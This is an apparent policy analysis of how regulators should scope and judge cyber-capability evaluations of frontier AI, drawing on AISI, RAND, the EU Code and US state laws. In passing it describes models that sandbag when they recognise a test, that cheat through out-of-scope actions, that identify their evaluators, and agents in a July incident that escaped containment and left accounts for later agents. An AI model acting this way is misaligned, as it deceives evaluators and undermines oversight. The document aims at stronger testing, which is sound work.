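Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A hypothetical example could assume that tokens cost $2 per million and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

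| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1% | $4 | $400 |
| 10 million tokens | 10% | $20 | $200 |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | $100 | $333 |

A gang willing to attack any hospital would choose the middle row, while one that wants a particular hospital and may get only one chance would pay for the last row. An evaluator who looked only for the cheapest success would stop at 10 million tokens and report a third of the success rate the model can reach.

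Cost per success also allows a fairer comparison between cheap and expensive models. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheaper models can overtake the best ones because users can afford to give them more time. A rule that allows every model the same number of tokens hides this advantage.

Developers can't easily argue that these evaluations are too expensive. At AISI's cap of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. At that average, five runs of each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550.

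### How many attempts

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, it has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In general, a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts.

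The 30 per cent figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the 97 per cent figure applies to one who can keep trying. GPT-6 Astra's results also depend on how successes are counted. According to Irregular, it solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once but averaged 52 per cent on the evasion group.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. The table shows the highest success rate consistent with a run of failures, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound.

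| Failures with no success | Highest rate still possible | Chance of a success in five tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 20 | 14% | 53% |
| 59 | 5% | 22% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

The two-sided interval used earlier gives an upper limit of 31 per cent for ten failures. On either figure, a developer whose model failed ten times can't rule out a better-than-even chance that a gang would succeed within five tries.

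To rule out a success rate of 5 per cent or more, the evaluator needs 59 failures in a row. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 59 runs at that price would cost about $9,900. Failed runs may cost more because they continue until the budget runs out. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs at least 93 runs in total, with no second success, to support the same claim. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because an evaluator who can keep adding runs until the results look favourable will eventually get a favourable result by chance.

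This arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, always defeats three of ten hospital networks and never defeats the other seven. Its average success rate is 30 per cent, but ten attempts on any one of those seven would all fail. An evaluator can detect this by making repeated attempts on several networks and reporting the results for each network.

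An attempt can also benefit from earlier ones. RAND saw one model save time by using what a different model had already done to the target. AISI reports that in its July incident, an agent left instructions and accounts on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. The evaluator should therefore restore the target before every run and check that nothing from earlier runs remains elsewhere. If the attacker profile includes a team that shares its findings, the evaluator can allow sharing within an attempt and count the whole team's work as one attempt.

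### Safeguards on or off

A model can have several layers of protection. Its training may lead it to refuse, separate filters (often called classifiers) may block a request or an answer, and the developer may suspend a suspicious account. "Safeguards off" could mean the evaluator removed only one of these. In the July tests, AISI had the filters switched off, which doesn't by itself remove refusals that come from training. A rule should require the evaluator to list the layers that remained and count refusals separately from failed attempts.

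Capability tests need the safeguards off, so their results describe a version that customers can't buy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes this warning about its own findings. But if a developer lets anyone download a model, users can remove its safeguards themselves, so the results also describe the released product.

If a product stays on the developer's servers, it should be tested with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that, in a set of jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can ask again. If every request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that at least one of ten requests succeeded. Real requests aren't independent, and the developer might close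 the account before the tenth. To judge the product, an official therefore needs a test of how all the safeguards together hold up against persistent attackers.

The result also depends on which version of the product the evaluator tests. Booz Allen gave two OpenAI models the same attack task and told them to avoid detection. The general model refused but the version adapted for cybersecurity work carried out the attack, so a developer that sells both versions needs to test each one.

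The RAND trial shows how the two questions can be confused. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much 2025 products helped people, including the delays that safeguards caused. A low figure from such a trial can't show that a stolen copy of the model would be equally unhelpful.

### When a model recognises the test

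A model may do worse on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers train models to avoid dangerous actions, and an unexplained order to take over a network looks a lot like a check on whether that training worked. A model could also learn in training that high scores on such tests lead to restrictions, and it might then underperform to avoid those restrictions. More innocently, it might treat an artificial network as a puzzle and stop early.

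Recognizing a test can also have the opposite effect, because a model that believes its victims are fictional may attack them more freely. AISI still can't tell when the agents in its July incident thought they were in a test, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

Recognition matters most when a developer uses failures as evidence of safety. Evaluators can't read a model's intentions, but they can report several things that bear on the problem:

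- how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and its success rate in those runs compared with the others;
- whether its score changes when the evaluator removes obvious clues, such as a machine named "target-1";
- whether it fails easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind;
- whether a little extra training on similar tasks raises its score sharply, which would suggest that it already had the ability.

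Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, removing clues may make a network harder to understand, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* includes work on reading agents' transcripts and on a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, which both help evaluators look for such signs systematically. If several signs appear together, the official should treat the failures as inconclusive.

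### Two attackers under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluators to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as misuse actors could. The elicitation this requires depends on the attacker profile. It would differ between the Code's own group of ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million and an amateur with $200 and no security training.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, and treating a euro as a dollar, one per cent of the professionals' budget would pay for roughly 60 such runs. Whether the budget includes wages therefore has little effect on how much computing the professionals can afford, but it greatly affects how many experts can direct the model.

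The amateur's $200 would buy about 87 million tokens, slightly more than the median run uses. A developer that capped the amateur's test at 2.5 million tokens would be assuming an attacker who spends less than $6. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that small budgets show what poorly resourced attackers can do. This is right in principle, but a small budget now buys a lot of computing.

| Condition | Ten professionals | Amateur |
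|---|---|---|
| Direction | Nobody in some runs, security experts in others | People without security training |
| Tools and scaffold | Attack scaffold, cooperating agents, possibly a model with extra training in hacking | An agent that anyone can buy |
| Budget | Raised until more stops helping | $200 per person |
| Repetition | At least 59 runs on each network to support a claim of inability | Enough people to detect a stated difference |
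| Safeguards | Off | On, but with jailbreaks that people can find online; off if the model is free to download |

The amateur's column adds to the professionals' column and can't replace it, because the Code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation regardless of which attacker the developer chooses. The amateur's column may also be more expensive. If 59 runs used 100 million tokens each, they would cost about $13,600 at Zero Energy's price, plus the experts' time. An uplift study with 240 people working eight hours each, at an invented rate of $50 an hour, would cost $96,000. A developer could reasonably reuse one such study for several minor versions of a model, but not after a change like the one from chatbots to agents.

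### Whether full elicitation overstates the risk

Developers can object that a test with every setting at its most favourable is unrealistic, because few criminals have a model with its safeguards off, a scaffold that experts have adapted to it, and a victim who does nothing to stop them during 59 attempts. Mathur reports that AISI itself said public models have safeguards and monitoring, and that an attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its security team. If officials treat the highest score as a forecast, they may restrict a model that would have done little harm. Defenders would then lose access to it too, and RAND points out that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders.

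An official needs the highest score to decide how well the developer must guard the model against theft and whether the public can safely download it, because a thief can choose the settings and nobody can recall a model once it is public. The score is a poor forecast of how many hospitals criminals will attack next year. When deciding whether the developer can offer the model through an ordinary subscription, the official should give more weight to the tests with safeguards on and to the uplift studies.

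Ordinary conditions also change quickly. Almost everyone in a trial that ended in January 2026 failed the harder RAND challenges, but by June RAND had reported that an agent could solve them all for less than $20. An official who had dismissed the highest scores as unrealistic in January would have had reason to reconsider by June.

The objection is more convincing when success is very expensive. Suppose Heron needs $40,000 of computing to take over a well-defended hospital network, while a human expert could do it for $10,000. Most gangs would hire the expert, and the official could reasonably treat the risk as low for now. But the median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by about 61 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Two falls of that size would cut Heron's cost to about $6,100.

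## Who tests, for how long, and what must be reported

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, reports that an outside firm tested it on a simulated hospital network and that Heron failed every time. That statement would be true whether the firm had four weeks with a version that never refused or three days with one that refused half its instructions. An official who did not watch the test could not tell from the statement which had happened.

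### Meeting the Code's conditions on paper

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's Code of Practice sets conditions for every team that carries out a full evaluation, whether or not the team works for the developer. Samwald and colleagues want each team to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. The developer must also give the team:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
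- relevant information, such as training data and the results of earlier evaluations;
- enough time, with "at least 20 business days" given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, partly so that the team can find refusals and software bugs that lower the score.

Heron's developer could satisfy much of this wording with little effort. The Code gives three years' work in a directly relevant field as one example of a suitable qualification, so the developer could appoint network engineers who have never evaluated an AI model. The Code also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which obeys without refusing, but only "if it exists". A developer that never made one could hand over the ordinary model with its filters off, and that model might still refuse. The AI Office could object that this isn't state-of-the-art elicitation. A clearer rule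 would require the developer to produce a helpful-only version or show that refusals didn't affect the result.

Appendix 3.5 adds independent external evaluators. They must know the field, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect the developer's secrets. The developer hires them, and none of these qualifications covers financial ties to the developer. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a short test. The developer may also rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.

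EU financial rules let the authority stop a bank from hiring unsuitable testers. An AI authority could go further and assign evaluators from an approved list, with developers paying into a common fund. Developers would no longer choose their testers, but qualified testers would still be scarce. If only three firms can run a difficult cyber range, some developers will have to wait or use a weaker firm.

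The Code waives outside evaluation in two cases. One is for the "similarly safe" models discussed earlier. The other is when a developer fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the appendix doesn't regulate the terms of the call. Heron's developer could offer a fee that no competent firm would accept, wait 20 days and release the model with a paragraph about uncertainty. An official should ask for the text of the call, the replies and the reasons for each rejection. A stricter rule could also give the developer a reason to find an evaluator, by requiring it to protect the model as if it had reached the next risk tier until an outsider has tested it.

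### What fits into 20 business days

Twenty business days is about 28 calendar days, or 672 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator doing one run at a time could finish about 15. The 59 runs needed to rule out a 5 per cent success rate would take about 105 days. Running four at once would take about 27 days, leaving almost no time for anything else.

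The period is therefore enough only if the developer lets the evaluator run many copies of the model in parallel and the range already exists. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. RAND's trial of people using AI also took about five months, so a new uplift study wouldn't fit either. The Code partly addresses this by requiring that the time suit the method and its novelty, and that evaluators have time to design, debug and analyse the test as well as run it. But 20 days is the only number in the provision, so a developer in a hurry will probably treat it as the standard.

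The Federal Register text of the American executive order sets a 30-day maximum for government access, where the Code suggests a minimum.

A rule should also specify when the testing period starts. If the login fails for a week, or the developer replaces the model halfway through, the evaluator loses days that still count toward that period. Replacing the model can also change the result, so the evaluator should test the version the developer intends to release (with its safeguards removed where the question requires it) or repeat the most important runs on that version.

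### How much access to give

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what outsiders can see. A model with its safeguards off is useful to criminals, and a competitor would like to know how the developer trained it.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these dangers for RUSI, a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google supported the project, which does not cover government testers such as AISI. The paper borrows three levels of access from earlier research, and the last column of the table applies them to cyber evaluations.

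| Level | What the evaluator gets | Use in a cyber evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Running the model on exercises and simulated networks |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, the raw reasoning, and the ability to train the model further | Looking for signs that the model recognised the test, and bringing out more of its ability |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its training data and internal documents | Looking inside the model for abilities that it conceals |

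Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove the model's safety training or plant a hidden weakness that affects every later user. Reading the weights carries a high risk of theft. Even an evaluator who only sends questions could collect enough answers to train a partial copy. The ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. In one real case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

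For cyber evaluations, the trade-off is milder than it appears in the table. The safeguards-off model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator's scaffold sends it instructions and runs the commands it returns, so nobody outside the company needs the weights. If the evaluator wants to train the model further on hacking tasks, the developer can do the training to the evaluator's instructions or provide a sealed environment for it. The remaining danger is that a criminal could steal a login and gain access to a hacking model that never refuses. Logins that expire automatically and physical security keys, both among the report's recommended controls, would reduce that danger with little effect on the test.

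The three levels also don't specify which safeguards are on. An evaluator at any level could be given a model that refuses some requests or one that never refuses. A rule that requires "grey-box access" would therefore need to specify the safeguards separately. RUSI's report finds no agreed meaning for "adequate access", the phrase used in the Code, and leaves developers, evaluators and policymakers to define it. For cyber evaluations, a drafter could define it as unlimited parallel runs of the model version with the fewest safeguards, access to its raw reasoning, and a way to have it trained further.

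RUSI's report recommends that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions to prevent theft, but the Code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission, because a developer that sees the test can train the next model to pass or fail it. Both concerns are legitimate, and after the escapes of July 2026, a test that leaves no record would also be hard to defend. The developer could log who connected, when, and how many tokens they used, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts sealed and opens them to investigators if something goes wrong.

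### The dispute over classified tests

Even when the evaluator is outside the company, others may be unable to check its work. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, the US government tests models against a benchmark and threshold that are both secret.

Secrecy protects the test questions. It also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A classified test can also use unpublished attack methods known to intelligence agencies, which a private evaluator can't do.

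Hickok, who heads an advocacy organisation called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that nobody outside can tell how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Developers' staff may not learn the details unless they have security clearance. Hickok's wider complaint is about the power of intelligence agencies, but her objection applies even if the testers are honest, because they can still make mistakes.

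AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, so readers could treat the result as weaker evidence. If a classified range had the same fault, only people with clearance could notice it, and they might be the same people who built the range.

The government's civilian testers were not fully open before the order either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that earlier agreements between NIST and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, didn't provide for public transparency about testing. NIST's AI centre published some assessments anyway. Hickok cites news reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the centre to stop publishing them.

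#### A second assessor

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. She argues that without outside validation, no one with the relevant expertise can catch errors.

The criticism is somewhat overstated. The Treasury and CISA help build the benchmark. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, lists NIST and two White House offices among those consulted on the threshold, and the NSA's director must also consult others before deciding on a model. Still, all of these bodies are in the executive branch, and the NSA takes part at both stages.

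Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They also already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already hold defence contracts.

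Liu's plan would reduce testers' dependence on AI companies more than their dependence on the government. A laboratory that doesn't need OpenAI's money can tell OpenAI that its model is dangerous, but it may find it harder to tell the NSA that the benchmark is badly designed, since the NSA is part of the department that pays the laboratory. Outsiders would also still have to trust what both bodies say about the results. Even so, a second team that reruns the test could find a misconfigured router, and the plan would not require the government to declassify anything.

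A government could disclose more without revealing the test itself. An agency could publish the attacker profile, the type of network, the defences, the budget and the pass line, while keeping the flaws and the network's layout secret. It could release old tests once models solve them every time. A developer could train a model to score just below a published pass line, but developers that set their own pass lines can already do this. The agency could also withhold details that would reveal an intelligence method, provided that cleared reviewers from outside the agency can see them.

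### Auditing the company or testing the model

Several American proposals rely on auditors. An auditor may check only that the company followed its own policy, whereas an evaluator uses the model to attack a network and reports what happened.

#### Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law (SB 315) takes effect in January 2027, and from January 2028 large developers must hire an auditor every year. Like California's SB 53, it requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's section on frameworks and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

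Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That is an improvement, because a company that promised a network test and skipped it would now risk discovery. But the auditor doesn't have to test a model. If Heron's framework promises 200 multiple-choice questions and the developer asks all 200, the auditor can find full compliance.

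An auditor may be able to go further. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version before the final one) puts the duty to have a framework in the same section as a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section could ask whether 200 questions support the claim that Heron is safe. The developer could answer that the bill exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

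The bill is stricter than the Code on financial conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can require it to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking.

State officials may see less than the auditor does. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The developer could therefore black out the most important tests.

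#### Other bills and pledges

The idea of government-licensed auditors is spreading. DLA Piper describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license organisations to audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system.

California legislators introduced two bills in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies examine and certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. A developer that could choose among competing certifiers might have chosen a lenient one. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, but would not have required a cyber evaluation.

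The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are mostly matters of company governance, so the auditor could do the job without running a model.

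Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reports that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could see models that the company uses internally but never releases, which a duty tied to market release would miss. But they would depend on the company for computing power, information and perhaps permission to publish. The pledges will be much more useful if the evaluators can report concerns directly to a regulator.

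| Route | What the outsider checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | The model | Voluntary code, used as evidence of compliance |
| Executive Order 14409 | The model, against a secret standard | Voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance with the framework rules, and its internal controls | Binding, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The model, against a private certifier's standards | Bill; certification optional |
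| California AB 1405, as introduced | Neither; it concerns the auditors | Bill |
| White House accord | Mainly the company's controls | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the model and the company's own tests | Pledge |

An audit of adherence is only as good as the policy it checks. If the law fixed the attacker, target and operator conditions, the Illinois auditor would be checking that the developer had run a demanding test, and the two routes would support each other. An annual audit still couldn't replace a test before each release, because a developer that releases a model every three months could release four between audits.

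### What the report must contain

Officials can judge a test only by what its report discloses. The engrossed Illinois bill usefully requires audit reports to name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, describe the method and the information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature certifying the results. A report on a cyber evaluation needs all of this and much more.

| What the report states | What it lets the official notice |
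|---|---|
| The exact version tested and every safeguard left on | That refusals lowered the score, or that the developer released a different version |
| Who tested, their experience, who chose and paid them, and who could edit the report | That the evaluator had reason to be lenient |
| What access and time the evaluator requested, and what the developer refused | That the test was weaker than the evaluator wanted |
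| The attacker, harm, network, defences and starting point | That the test covered a different attack from the one in the risk scenario |
| The scaffold, human help, and token budget per attempt and in total | That a small budget caused the failures |
| Every run, including abandoned ones, with results for each network | That someone left out inconvenient runs |
| The result that would have counted as dangerous, with proof that the evaluator fixed it beforehand | That the developer moved the pass line |
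| Transcripts of runs that the official selects at random | Bugs, refusals, or signs that the model recognised the test |
| Any action outside the permitted systems | That the containment failed |
| Each redaction, with a reason | That the missing part is essential to the conclusion |

Most of these items take little extra work to report, because a competent evaluator records them anyway. The chemical and biological test reports described earlier show that developers can report most such details. The main exception is the transcripts, because runs of 70 million tokens are far too long for an official to read, and the regulator will need a specialist or software to search them.

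The regulator should receive the full version directly from the evaluator, at the same time as the developer. The public version can leave out unpatched flaws and the details of the range. It should still include the evaluator's conclusion in the evaluator's own words, because a developer that writes the summary can turn "we could not test this properly" into "we found no evidence of risk".

With these items included, Heron's report might read as follows. The evaluator had 12 business days, and the developer turned down its request for 20. The evaluator asked for a version without refusals and received the ordinary one with its filters off. It made 12 attempts with 10 million tokens each. Three were lost to a server fault and the other nine failed, five of them after Heron refused an instruction. The official could then work out that nine genuine failures would be consistent with a success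 rate of up to 28 per cent (the one-sided 95 per cent bound). The official could also see that only four of the nine, those without a refusal, provide much evidence of what Heron can do, and that four failures are consistent with a rate of up to 53 per cent.

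## Drafting a scope requirement and judging a submission against it

Suppose a draft law contains the sentence "The developer shall conduct appropriate evaluations of cyber capability." A developer could satisfy it with a set of multiple-choice questions, and an official who objected could rely only on the word "appropriate." A drafter can improve the requirement by splitting it into eight fields and deciding how firmly the law should settle each one.

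The law can set a fixed minimum, such as a number of days, for conditions that change slowly and are easy to check. A duty to justify, under which the developer chooses but must give reasons that an official may reject, suits choices that differ from model to model. For details that go out of date faster than a legislature can act, the law can refer to a technical standard, a separate document that an authority can update without new legislation.

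### An illustrative clause

This clause is an illustration, not existing law. It would apply before a developer releases a model or lets it run unattended inside the company.

1. Claim: Before testing, the developer shall state which harm it claims the model can't cause or help to cause, and which result would disprove the claim.
2. Attacker profile: The evaluator shall test the claim for an amateur, for a group of ten professionals, and for the model acting without human direction. The technical standard sets each attacker's skills and budget.
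3. Stages: The evaluator shall test the attack from the attacker's starting point to the harm. The developer shall assume that the model can complete any untested stage, unless it justifies a different assumption.
4. Target environment: The evaluator shall use simulated networks listed in the technical standard, without internet access unless the authority approves it. The evaluator shall state whether each important difference from a real target makes the attack easier or harder.
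5. Operator conditions: The evaluator shall test capability on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and shall separately test the safeguards on the product that customers will receive. The technical standard sets the tools and the minimum budget per attempt.
6. Runs: To support a claim that the model can't complete an attack, the evaluator shall make enough valid runs on each network to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of 5 per cent or more. For a claim about help to people, the evaluator shall recruit enough participants to detect the difference set in the technical standard.
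7. Evaluator: The authority shall assign an independent external evaluator, who shall have at least 20 business days of working access to the model.
8. Report: The evaluator shall send the full report, including every run and transcript, to the authority and the developer at the same time, at least ten business days before release.

### Reasons for each choice

No law can list every harm a model might cause, so the law should require a justification for the claim being tested. It can also require that a test could disprove the claim. "People without security training can't use Heron to encrypt a hospital group's patient records" would qualify, because an evaluator could watch such people try (Heron is the invented model from earlier sections). "Heron poses an acceptable risk" would not, because no test result could disprove it.

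The three attackers are a fixed minimum because a developer that picks its own attacker has a reason to pick a weak one. The attackers' budgets belong in the technical standard because the price of an attack changes from one model to the next.

Testing every stage would be expensive and sometimes unnecessary, so the developer may skip some. It must justify each omission, and the model is presumed capable of any stage left untested. Heron's developer could skip testing whether Heron can trick staff into revealing a password, as long as it accepts that Heron probably can. To claim that Heron can't, it would have to produce evidence.

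The target network belongs in the technical standard because new models can solve a network soon after the authority lists it. The standard should also say how to hide the evaluator's identity. AISI ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent named the organisation and identified one of its human operators. A model that can do this during a cyber evaluation can probably also tell that it is being tested.

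Among the operator conditions, the version without refusals is a fixed minimum, because the reason for using it won't go out of date. The tools and budget will go out of date, so they belong in the standard. The account used to test the safeguards can affect the result. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, so an evaluator who sends hundreds of hacking requests from one account may trigger them and measure stronger safeguards than a criminal with a new account would meet. The standard should therefore require testing from several ordinary accounts, and a separate result for accounts that the developer has flagged.

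The clause sets a confidence level instead of a number of runs. If no run succeeds, 59 runs are enough to meet it. The 5 per cent threshold is a policy choice. A legislature worried about gangs that attack hundreds of hospitals could choose 1 per cent, which would take 299 runs.

The word "valid" in that field also matters because models sometimes try to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested in AISI's cyber evaluations did so at least some of the time. AISI defines cheating as any prohibited or out-of-scope action a model takes to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests. If Heron steals the answer from the scoring software, the run isn't a failure, but it also doesn't show that Heron could have reached the patient records. The evaluator should report such runs separately, along with refusals and server faults. If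 12.6 per cent of Heron's runs were invalid, the evaluator would need about 68 runs to get 59 valid ones.

The evaluator's independence is a fixed minimum because it doesn't depend on technology, and because a developer can nearly always find a plausible reason to prefer a tester it knows. The report is also a fixed minimum, except for its file format. Officials will need help with the transcripts, and could use Transect, an open-source tool released by AISI that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

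The authority can draw on existing work when it writes the technical standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which AISI takes part in, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice for evaluations. But AISI's account of the meeting has "open questions" in its title, so the authority would have to settle some points itself.

### A submission with public benchmarks only

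The developer of Wren, another invented model, submits only public benchmark results. Wren correctly answered 71 per cent of a set of security questions and solved 31 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public collection of hacking-competition exercises. The developer concludes that Wren "does not significantly help malicious actors".

Under the clause, the official can reject this submission without arguing about hacking. The developer named no harm, and nobody tested an attack from start to finish or used a listed network. The submission also omits the budget and the number of refusals. Under the original sentence, the official would have had to argue that public benchmarks weren't "appropriate", and the developer could have pointed to competitors that submitted the same thing.

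The missing details wouldn't make the score much more useful. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Claude Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, so the benchmark can't distinguish Mythos from anything stronger. Wren didn't complete every task, but its score doesn't show how it would do on a network. Published solutions in its training data may have raised the score and a small budget may have lowered it, and the official can't tell which error is larger.

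The rejection leaves open whether Wren is dangerous, and the developer has to run the network test before claiming that it isn't.

### A submission with ten failed runs

Heron's developer submits much better evidence. The evaluator used a version of Heron that doesn't refuse and ran it ten times on a listed hospital network, with 50 million tokens per run and no human direction. Heron failed every time. The developer claims that Heron can't reach the patient records, either alone or with human help.

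Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, so the evaluator needs 49 more runs. These would cost about $8,200 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range. The official should ask for them instead of rejecting the whole submission.

The official should also ask whether a human expert or another model has ever solved this network. If none has, the network may be unsolvable.

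The evaluator tested neither the amateur nor the professionals, so more runs of the same kind would support only the claim about Heron working alone. The transcripts might contradict the claim about human help. Suppose that in six of the ten runs Heron reached the server with the patient records and then stopped because its login had expired. A professional could probably have obtained a new login in a few minutes. All ten runs are failures by the agreed definition, but the official should not accept the claim about human help on this evidence.

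### Zero Energy as a submission

Suppose OpenAI had submitted AISI's report on Zero Energy as its evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI wrote the report for a different purpose, so the gaps in the table aren't faults in its work.

| Field | What the report satisfies | What it leaves unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A precise objective that AISI could verify | Whether the model could go on to steal or encrypt the research |
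| Attacker profile | The model acting without human direction | Help to amateurs or professionals |
| Stages | From a machine on the network to the administrator's secret | Breaking in from outside, and everything after the secret |
| Target environment | A hardened network without internet access, with many of its differences from real networks | Success against human defenders or cloud services |
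| Operator conditions | Cyber safeguards disabled; time, tokens and cost reported | How well the released product's safeguards hold |
| Runs | Success in every run | The success rate on other networks |
| Evaluator | A government body | Results from a full 20 business days of testing |
| Report | Public, including AISI's own mistake with the router | Whether the authority would have had it in time |

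If OpenAI had claimed that Astra couldn't take over a hardened network unaided, the official could have rejected the claim on this report alone. OpenAI might have replied that the misconfigured router gave Astra a better starting position than an outside attacker would have. But the clause requires a developer to assume that its model can complete an untested stage, so OpenAI would have had to show that Astra couldn't break in from outside. The official wouldn't have needed to wait for AISI's next version of the range.

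The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, even with the unintended help from the router mistake. Its failures are therefore better evidence of inability than they would have been on a correctly configured network. The official would still have to check that there were enough runs, and couldn't conclude anything about what Sol could do with an expert directing it.

The timing would have been a problem. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. Twelve runs at the median length would take about 185 hours, nearly twice the four days available, so AISI presumably ran several at once. Four days of testing was enough to find a danger but would have been a poor basis for declaring the model safe. AISI published its results on 1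 December, but an official would have needed them before the release, along with confirmation that the released version was the one AISI had tested.

Diario TI also relays a report that the NCSC reviewed the network's design and found no complete route to the objective. Both Astra models then found one. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to satisfy the clause by stating that experts examined a network and found no such route.

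### When models solve the test

An authority that reviews its list of networks once a year will often update it too late. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget. CyberScoop reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. AISI later revised this to about five months, and two models then beat that trend too. At five months per doubling, the length grows more than fivefold between annual reviews. AISI also says it can't tell from its evidence how the rate will change, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

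The authority should therefore review the list whenever a model solves a listed network in most of its runs, and keep at least one finished network in reserve.

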